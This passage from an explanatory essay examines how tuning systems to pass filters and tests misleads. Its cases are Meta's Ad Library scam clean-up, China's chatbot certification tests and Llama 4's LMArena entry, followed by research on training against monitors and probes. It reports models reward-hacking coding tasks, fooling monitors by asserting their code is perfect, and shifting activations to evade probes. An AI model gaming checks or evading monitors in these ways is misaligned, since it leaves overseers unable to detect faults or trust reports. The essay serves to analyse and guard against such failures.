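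Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted apparent scams from both the library and Meta's platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator in Japan's governing party said fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan didn't impose the verification rule, though it isn't clear how much the clean-up influenced that decision.

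Deleting real scam ads was partly an improvement, but the search results could improve far more than the platform did. Suppose 50,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 1,000 of them. Deleting those 1,000 removes every scam from the search results but only 2% of the scams on the platform. Meta also ran a wider enforcement drive in Japan at the time, so the true reduction was probably larger than deleting ads found through those searches would have produced alone. Reuters doesn't give a count of all scam ads in Japan before and after.

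According to the documents, the staff wanted to manage the "prevalence perception" of scams and make problem ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta then compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries. It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hides the ones it has already blocked. Meta's systems now also recheck ads whenever they appear in a new search, so anyone who searches the library alters the sample they are trying to measure.

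Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that removing scam ads was misleading. He said the deletions also clean the platform, which the documents support. He also said that fewer scams in the Ad Library mean fewer on the platform, but that inference is reliable only if the searches are still a fair sample of what users see. Stone added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. That measure doesn't depend on Ad Library searches, but it comes from Meta, isn't specific to Japan, and also reflects how often people report the scams they see.

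Meta also estimated how often it showed users scam ads. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (November 2025) cites an internal figure of 15 billion a day. This isn't directly comparable to the number of ads in search results, but it shows that Meta had a measure other than the one regulators were using.

Cost helps explain Meta's choice. The company estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. Deleting whatever the regulators' searches turned up was presumably much cheaper. In models of gaming, too, people who can reach the same score in two ways choose the one that takes less effort.

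After Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser, the company verified advertisers there. Meta's own tests in markets with such rules found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports a 96% fall in investment scams over a year, but it had also begun scanning ads with its own AI system and set up a portal for reporting fraud. Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries, so a count of scams in Taiwan alone would overstate the worldwide reduction.

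### China's tests for chatbots

In China, a company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 1, 2025, explains how to test such a service. Its main tests of a model's outputs are as follows.

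| What the test covers | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum number sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the replies | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% mark is in the main text of the standard, and the other figures come from an appendix of reference methods. People check the replies to one sample of at least 1,000 questions, keyword lists and classifiers check the replies to another, and both samples must reach 90%.

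There is no single national exam paper, although Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* describes the test as a 2,000-question exam. Each company builds its own question banks and should update them at least monthly. Some may prepare far more questions than the minimum. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported a range of 20,000 to 70,000, in an article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. The authorities also test each model themselves with questions they don't publish, so companies know the pass marks and the categories of risk but not what their models will be asked.

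The 31 risks include subversion of the state, pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Many of the rules concern political speech that people elsewhere wouldn't consider harmful. People who define harm differently may therefore disagree about whether a chatbot that learns to avoid such speech has improved.

Like a benchmark average, the 90% pass mark can hide consistent failure on one risk. For services such as medical information, one of the 31 risks is content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on this risk, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. If the pharmacy's chatbot answered all ten with a wrong dose, it would lose one percentage point and could still pass.

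The standard encourages companies to collect test questions that make the model produce risky output, use them to optimise the model, and test it again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults if the final test uses new questions. According to the standard, companies also generally use classifiers both to filter training data and to assess outputs. A company that used the same classifier for both would create the same loop that researchers created with Perspective.

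Several features of the process reduce these risks. Human checkers may notice harm that a classifier misses. The standard seems to allow for this in its checks of training data, where the pass mark is 96% for human checks and 98% for automated ones. The 90% mark for replies applies to what the model writes before any further processing, so a company can't reach it just by adding an output filter. According to Guangzhou's official filing guide, applicants must supply test accounts with and without the added moderation. A tester can compare the two to see how much the product depends on its filter.

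Guangzhou's guide also makes repeated tuning part of the procedure. A company whose service fails revises its documents or adjusts the model in response to the regulator's feedback, then applies again. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which drew on interviews with several Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that a company might fine-tune its model several times before the CAC was satisfied. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. But the feedback may be vague. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, said that the reason for a first failure "wasn't very clear" and that passing took "a bit of guessing and adjusting".

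Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a model refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse, which is below the pass mark. On a random sample of 300 questions, it would still pass about 10% of the time. In five attempts with fresh samples, it would have about a 42% chance of passing at least once. Official reviews take months, so few companies would resubmit an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky pass. But they can rehearse in private as often as they like, and might mistake a lucky result for progress.

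Other firms sell help with the process. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a writer posed as a student founder and contacted sellers on Taobao, a shopping site. They quoted prices from ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). One offered to write the application in 15 working days, with a full refund if the authorities rejected it, but customers would have to optimise the model themselves.

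BotSmart tests models for "ideological alignment" and grades their outputs with its own model, while RealAI sells adversarial testing and monitoring after launch. According to Telecom Live's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, some agencies work like test-preparation services and help companies train their chatbots to pass the test. Such training could make a model follow the rules more reliably in general, or only on questions like those in the test. The published accounts don't include results from before and after the training, so they don't show which happened.

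Outside measurements provide only limited evidence about whether tuning made the chatbots safer. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested five popular chatbots in March 2025, sending each of 80 politically sensitive queries five times in English, five in simplified Chinese and five in traditional Chinese. All five services used filters outside the model. Most blocked the same queries consistently but were much less consistent in blocking replies. The evidence is limited because the tests concerned censorship and took place before the standard came into force.

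Woo (2025), in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. This suggests that some of the products' compliance comes from the surrounding service, not the models. Researchers outside China also told Woo that Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography. But Chinese and American chatbots differ in their training data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tests.

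### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

LMArena is a website where visitors compare replies from two models and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into a rating for each model. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised Llama 4 Maverick with an LMArena rating of 1417. The launch text, quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, attributed this score to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version for download.

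LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer replies in them, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the released version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

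Both versions faced the same kind of vote, so the difference in rank suggests that tuning for conversation helped on this leaderboard. It doesn't show that the experimental version gave better answers, because visitors may have liked its style, its content or both, and the votes don't distinguish between these. LMArena is also not a safety filter, so the case is evidence about tuning to a score, not about harm.

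Meta replied that it often experiments with different versions and that this one was optimised for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But readers couldn't tell from the label that the result might not apply to the model they could download. LMArena later changed its rules. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports him saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

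A company can create a similar mismatch without trying to impress anyone. If the pharmacy tests its chatbot with one system prompt and launches it with another, the test results are for a different version from the one customers use.

### Why tuning to a filter leaves little public trace

Each of these cases became public in a different way. Reuters obtained internal documents from Meta, China published the standard behind its tests, and anyone could download the released version of Llama 4 and notice that it behaved differently from the version that was tested.

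A deployer that tunes a chatbot to a moderation filter usually leaves no comparable evidence. It makes the changes in a private prompt or training run and sees the block rate on a private dashboard. The filter's provider may see that blocks have fallen, but it often won't know why. Outsiders can't compare the new chatbot with the old one once the deployer has replaced it. Employees may not know that a change gamed the filter, so they may have nothing to disclose.

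Public accounts of companies tuning AI systems to pass an output filter are scarce. The closest are forum posts about OpenAI's moderation checks, which include no measurements of harm, and Wahi's production report, which didn't test a harm filter. This scarcity is little evidence of how common the practice is, because there would be few public cases whether it was common or rare.

| | Fixed test | What companies changed | Evidence from outside the tuning | Response |
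|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Ad Library | Regulators' keyword searches | Deleted the scams that these searches found, and changed what searches return | Meta says user reports of scams fell by 50%, but there is no count for Japan | Meta denies misleading anyone and says the deletions also clean its platforms |
| Chinese chatbots | Published pass marks and risk categories, plus unpublished official questions | Models and application documents, sometimes over several rounds | Outside tests found inconsistent blocking of replies, but didn't compare models before and after tuning | Government agencies didn't respond to the Wall Street Journal, and the coverage has no reply from chatbot makers about tuning |
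| Llama 4 on LMArena | Visitors' votes | Meta entered a version tuned for conversation | The released version ranked below several older models in the same kind of vote, with no separate measure of quality | Meta says that it often tries different versions |

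## Independent checks on a system that passes its filter

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a chatbot that passes its filter has become safer, but the deployer can find out. The most direct way is to have people read replies that the filter passed. A deployer can also try to calculate the harm rate from the filter's counts, or score the replies with a second filter that was not used in the tuning. The last two methods take less human labour, but tuning can make both less reliable.

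### Reading the replies that passed

Suppose a pharmacist reads 300 randomly chosen replies that passed the filter and finds none harmful. If a share *p* of all passing replies were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 1%, so the pharmacist can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For a sample of *n* replies with none harmful, the limit is about 3/*n*.

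Comparing two versions of a chatbot takes far more reading. In the 10,000-output example, one round of retraining lowers the share of passing outputs that are harmful from 1.0% to 0.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, reviewers would need to read about 14,000 passing outputs from each version.

Random samples are also a poor way to find rare, severe harm. If one passing reply in 10,000 recommends a dose that could kill a child, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one. But if all these dangerous replies answer questions about children's doses, and such questions make up 2% of the traffic, one in 200 replies to them is dangerous and reviewers need to read only about 600. Multiplying the rate in this group by the group's share of traffic gives its contribution to the overall rate. Targeted sampling works only if someone knows where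 to look, so reviewers also need a random sample to find harms that nobody expected. Selecting the replies with the highest risk scores wouldn't help them find a wrong dose that the filter rates as safe.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared human review with the automatic checks on a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The product's automatic gate failed none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. One kind of fault they describe occurs when a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms an order that already contains dairy.

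The gate had a perfect record because it failed a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule. Nobody had connected it to the language model judge, which often detected the defects. The study therefore doesn't measure what a harm filter would miss. The test conversations also included many difficult orders, so defects would probably be rarer in conversations with ordinary customers.

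Human reviewers miss things too. When two people independently read 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. If a reviewer notices only half of the harmful replies, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on their true rate at 2%, not 1%. A reviewer who doesn't know the right dose of paracetamol can't tell how many replies get it wrong, however many they read.

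### Correcting the block rate

Since reading is slow, a deployer might prefer to work out the harm rate from the block rate. Solving the block rate formula for the share of harmful outputs gives

harm rate = (block rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. The correction works well if the error rates are measured on the same kind of material as the count. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a classifier flagged 26.1% of add-ons for AI agents as having security flaws. On a validation set of 200 add-ons, the classifier had a recall of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%, so the corrected estimate was 26.5%.

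In the 10,000-output example, the formula gives the correct harm rate for the original generator: (4.97% − 2%) / (76.25% − 2%) = 4.0%. After one round of retraining, the block rate is about 2.3%. A deployer who still uses the old recall of 76% gets a harm rate of 0.4%, but the true rate is 1.0%. The deployer would conclude that retraining had cut harm tenfold, when the actual reduction was fourfold. After a second round, the estimate is 0.2% and the true rate is 0.7%.

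The size of the error follows from the formula. If the false positive rate stays the same, then

estimated harm = true harm × (current recall − false positive rate) / (old recall − false positive rate)

The multiplier is 0.40 after the first round and 0.25 after the second. If tuning continued until harmful outputs passed as easily as harmless ones, the estimate would be zero however much harm remained. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accordingly lists a recall above the false positive rate as an assumption of the method. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula can't produce a positive result if the block rate is zero.

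*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses real data to show how badly borrowed error rates can mislead. A language model judged answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The denominator of the correction formula was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the 95% interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

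A deployer therefore has to measure recall again on the tuned system. With the current recall of 32%, the formula gives the correct 1.0% in the 10,000-output example. But a small error in the false positive rate can change this estimate a lot, because the block rate of 2.3% is close to the false positive rate of 2%. If the false positive rate were 2.2%, the formula would give only 0.3% for the same block rate. Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.2 points would take about 19,000 harmless outputs.

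Measuring recall also requires finding the harmful outputs that the filter missed. Suppose the provider lets reviewers read all 230 blocked outputs and 1,000 of the 9,770 that passed. They find 32 harmful outputs in the first group and 7 in the second. Scaling the 7 up to all 9,770 gives an estimate of 68 missed outputs and a recall of 32%. But a count of 7 is compatible with an expected count from about 3 to 14, so recall could be anywhere from 18% to 54%. The reviewers no longer need the formula, because the sample of passed outputs directly estimates how often harmful outputs reach users, at 7 in 1,000.

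*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends the correction only when people can't rate the outputs directly and the data on error rates are representative and plentiful. The most reliable method Fiedler tested starts from human labels on the model's own outputs. It adjusts the human result by the difference between the judge's average verdict on all outputs and its average on the labelled ones. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a nearly useless filter does little damage. Even this method put Gemma about 15 points ahead on the biology questions, three times its real lead.

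### Rejecting a version or training it to pass

A held-out filter gives the deployer a second check on the chatbot. The deployer tunes the chatbot against one filter, then runs another on the finished version and discards any version that fails. One might object that this is just a slower way of tuning the chatbot to pass both filters.

MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that rejecting a model for failing a test is different from training it to pass. Suppose that 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend, and that 90% of aligned models pass a test while 90% of misaligned models fail it. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass. If the developers discard every model that fails and try another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned.

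Now suppose they penalise failure during training. If small changes are enough to get a misaligned model past the test, MacDermott expects training to make those changes and leave the model misaligned. Every model then passes, so a model that passes still has only a 10% chance of being aligned. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10% is a guess about how training behaves. MacDermott compares the two cases to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. This works if the question surprises them, but not if they have already seen a poster offering a prize for the translation, because anyone can look it up.

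When a version fails, developers usually find out why and fix it rather than start afresh. In MacDermott's example, 82 of the 100 models fail, and 81 of those are misaligned. If the developers patch half of the failures just enough to pass and discard the rest, 59 models pass and only 16% of them are aligned. If they patch every failure, the aligned share returns to 10%. The pharmacy's developer would be doing this if it softened the tone again after a held-out filter flagged dosage questions. MacDermott acknowledges that developers use validation scores to choose what to try next, but notes that this has caused far less trouble in practice than training on the test.

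*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that a team's ideas come from the same people and share the same weaknesses, so each failure is a reason to expect less of the next attempt. Suppose that either half of a team's ideas work or only 1% do, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. A model that passes MacDermott's test on the first attempt then has a 75% chance of being aligned, but one that passes after five others have failed has a 25% chance. A report that a chatbot passed a held-out filter is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many earlier versions failed.

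According to the reply, training on a test is also not always worse than leaving it out of training. In MacDermott's example, passing the test improves a model's odds of being aligned ninefold, from 1:9 (10%) to 1:1 (50%). If training on the test made its results uninformative but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers would be better off training on it, although they couldn't learn this from the test.

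### When a held-out monitor fails too

MacDermott's calculation assumes that the held-out test works as well on the final model as it did before. In July 2026, Aether Research, an AI safety research group, reported experiments testing this assumption. The team trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems that it could pass by writing in the expected answers instead of solving them. The model earned a reward for passing, minus a penalty based on one monitor's suspicion score for its work. Other monitors scored the same work without affecting the reward.

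Four of the monitors were language models. Haiku 3 and a stronger DeepSeek model each came in two versions, one that read only the model's output and one that also read its reasoning. The other two monitors were probes that ran on a frozen copy of the original model.

The team measured how well each monitor separated cheating from honest work, partly by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, so a monitor can fail in two ways. These scores are invented.

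| | Average score of bad outputs | Average score of good outputs | Effect of a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.2 | Blocks most bad outputs and few good ones |
| Evaded monitor | 0.4 | 0.1 | Passes most of both, though a threshold of 0.25 would separate them |
| Degraded monitor | 0.8 | 0.7 | Blocks most of both, and no other threshold separates them well |

In one run, the team trained against the weak monitor that read both reasoning and output. The model learned to write, hundreds of times, that its code was perfect and excellent. This completely fooled the weak monitors. It didn't fool the strong ones, but they also rated honest solutions as more suspicious, because those contained the same claims. The AUC of the strong monitor that read both reasoning and output fell from 0.996 to 0.810, although nobody had trained against it. The gap between the average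 scores of cheating and honest work shrank from 3.75 standard deviations to 1.25.

A deployer with that strong monitor in reserve would still have noticed something wrong, since it flagged nearly everything. An evaded monitor is more dangerous because it stops flagging outputs. Aether's results suggest that held-out monitors are evaded more often than they are degraded. If so, a deployer could often make a held-out filter useful again by setting a new threshold, but would need human labels on the tuned system's outputs to choose it.

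The results for particular pairs of monitors are uncertain. Training against a probe seemed to degrade all the language model monitors, while training against a strong language model seemed to make most of the others more accurate. But the team used one model and one type of task, with only a few dozen runs, and some monitors got slightly worse even when the reward included no penalty. The strong monitors were also very hard to fool, so predictions about what would happen if a model did fool them are based on very small changes.

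Wong and colleagues found a similar spillover between language models. In three runs, the judge that they trained against became 43% less accurate, and three held-out judges from other developers became 30% to 34% less accurate. The intervals around these figures are wide, and the team suggests that stronger judges or better instructions might have held up. A plausible reason for the spillover is that the model gave reassuring explanations more often, and these can mislead any judge that reads text. Among the cheating replies, the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with one, and some replies printed "All tests passed!". For the pharmacy's chatbot, a program that compares each dose with the manufacturer's table would be a better check to keep in reserve than a second language model.

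### Which detectors to train on

AI safety researchers disagree about whether developers should train against their best detectors or save them for checking. Much of the debate is about interpretability tools, such as probes, that look for signs of deception inside a model. A deployer with two output filters faces the same choice on a smaller scale.

Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, argues for studying training on such tools. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to accept stand-ins based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as that it shouldn't behave well only because it recognises a test. Because training tends to find the easiest solution, a detector only has to be harder to fool than the good behaviour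 is to learn. Nanda adds that today's lie detectors are so unreliable that developers would lose little by giving them up as tests.

Critics reply that once a model has been trained against a detector, the detector's failure to flag anything is no longer evidence that the model is safe. One commenter on Nanda's essay wants interpretability tools kept as "our held-out test set for alignment". Developers can always find another training signal, but they have few ways to check the result, and the Aether experiments suggest that they can't yet predict which of those checks will still work after training. A company also has a strong incentive to accept a good score from a detector it has trained against.

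Both sides can be right. Suppose that of 100 possible versions of a product, 50 are safe, 40 are harmful in ways the detector catches, and 10 are harmful in ways it misses. Training against the detector rules out the 40. If the other two kinds stay in the same proportion, the chance of a safe product rises from 50% to 83%, but the chance of undetected harm also rises, from 10% to 17%. The chance of undetected harm falls below 10% only if training also raises the ratio of safe versions to undetected harmful ones from 5 to 1 to more than 9 to 1. Someone who mainly worries about ordinary faults would accept the trade, but someone who worries about rare disasters that give no warning would not, unless another detector was still available to check for them.

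Experiments have given mixed results on whether detectors still work after a model is trained against them. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested monitors on a fixed set of examples before and after training. When the monitor's score had only affected the reward, monitors still flagged nearly all the examples of cheating. When training had adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the monitor's score, the monitor flagged none of them in all 12 combinations of monitor and run. The text of the examples hadn't changed, so the model must have learned to represent it differently. But Wong and colleagues found that penalties in the reward were enough to shift a model's activations away from what a probe could detect, though only after cheating had become common.

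### Retraining the filter

The other way to keep a filter useful is to change it along with the generator. Nanda guessed that regularly retraining a probe would be riskier than leaving it fixed, because the model might stop representing harm in any form that a simple probe could detect. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tested this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They took two small models that readily answered harmful requests and trained them to move their activations to the harmless side of a probe.

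With fixed probes, the models satisfied the probe completely but remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale of how useful their replies were to someone seeking to do harm. When the team updated the probe after every training step, harm fell substantially. In a similar experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe type. The team used the same 100 test prompts to pick the best version of each model and to score it, so these scores are probably a little high.

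Nanda's fear didn't come true in these experiments. Probes trained from scratch on the finished models detected harm with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. But the test used examples from the same source as the training data, so it is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of harm.

The models also avoided harmful replies in odd ways. They explicitly refused at most 1% of the harmful requests. Asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, saying that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish. Many other replies were broken text, especially from one of the two models. A probe penalises harm but doesn't specify what a good reply looks like, so a pharmacy chatbot trained this way might answer questions about paracetamol with advice on something else. The honesty experiment had no such side effects.

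The success of updated probes carries over only partly to output filters. The team always retrained the probe on the same labelled texts, because only the model's representation of them had changed. An output filter reads only text, so updating it requires new labels on what the tuned chatbot now writes. In an experiment closer to this case, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from three earlier, unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as the monitor, and none ended in cheating. In new runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still kept cheating down, but the model's activations began to shift away from what the probe could detect. Labels from one tuned system may therefore give less protection against the next.

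An update that improves the filter can look like a setback because it raises the block rate. Suppose that after one round of retraining in the 10,000-output example, the provider improves the filter's recall on veiled harm from 20% to 60%. The number of harmful outputs that reach users falls from 68 to about 34, while the block rate rises from 2.3% to 2.6%. A deployer who judges by the block rate would want the old filter back or would start tuning the system against the new one.

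### Combining filters and limiting what they reveal

Adding filters helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on different parts of the same data and found that they weighted the model's activations quite differently. The probes' average similarity was 0.25, where identical probes would score 1. Wehner and Fritz take this as a reason to expect different blind spots, but probes that rely on different signals would still miss the same outputs if those signals always occurred together. In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen study, a group of linear probes raised honesty to 0.75, compared with 0.63 for a single probe, though with only 100 prompts, chance could explain much of that gap. In the harm experiments, the models evaded groups of fixed probes as they had evaded single ones.

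Once a deployer lets a second filter block replies and tunes the chatbot to reduce those blocks, that filter is no longer held out. A deployer with three filters might use two for blocking and keep the third for release decisions, ideally one that works on a different principle from the other two.

Deployers can also make it harder to fit the chatbot to the quirks of the filter they hold in reserve by limiting what they learn from it. If the filter returns only pass or fail and the deployer consults it ten times, there are 1,024 possible sequences of results, which can lead to at most 1,024 different final versions. Full scores on every reply would allow far more. Even with this limit, one lucky pass is enough to let through a version whose failures the filter can't detect.

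Limiting feedback has a drawback when the filter is part of training. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, greater influence of a monitor on the reward was linked to less cheating (a correlation of −0.65) and, less closely, to more evasion of probes (−0.24). When they instead dropped flagged replies from the training data, the model's activations didn't shift, but it still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had never recognised. A filter that reveals little is therefore more useful for a final check, like the Chinese regulator's unpublished questions, than for training.
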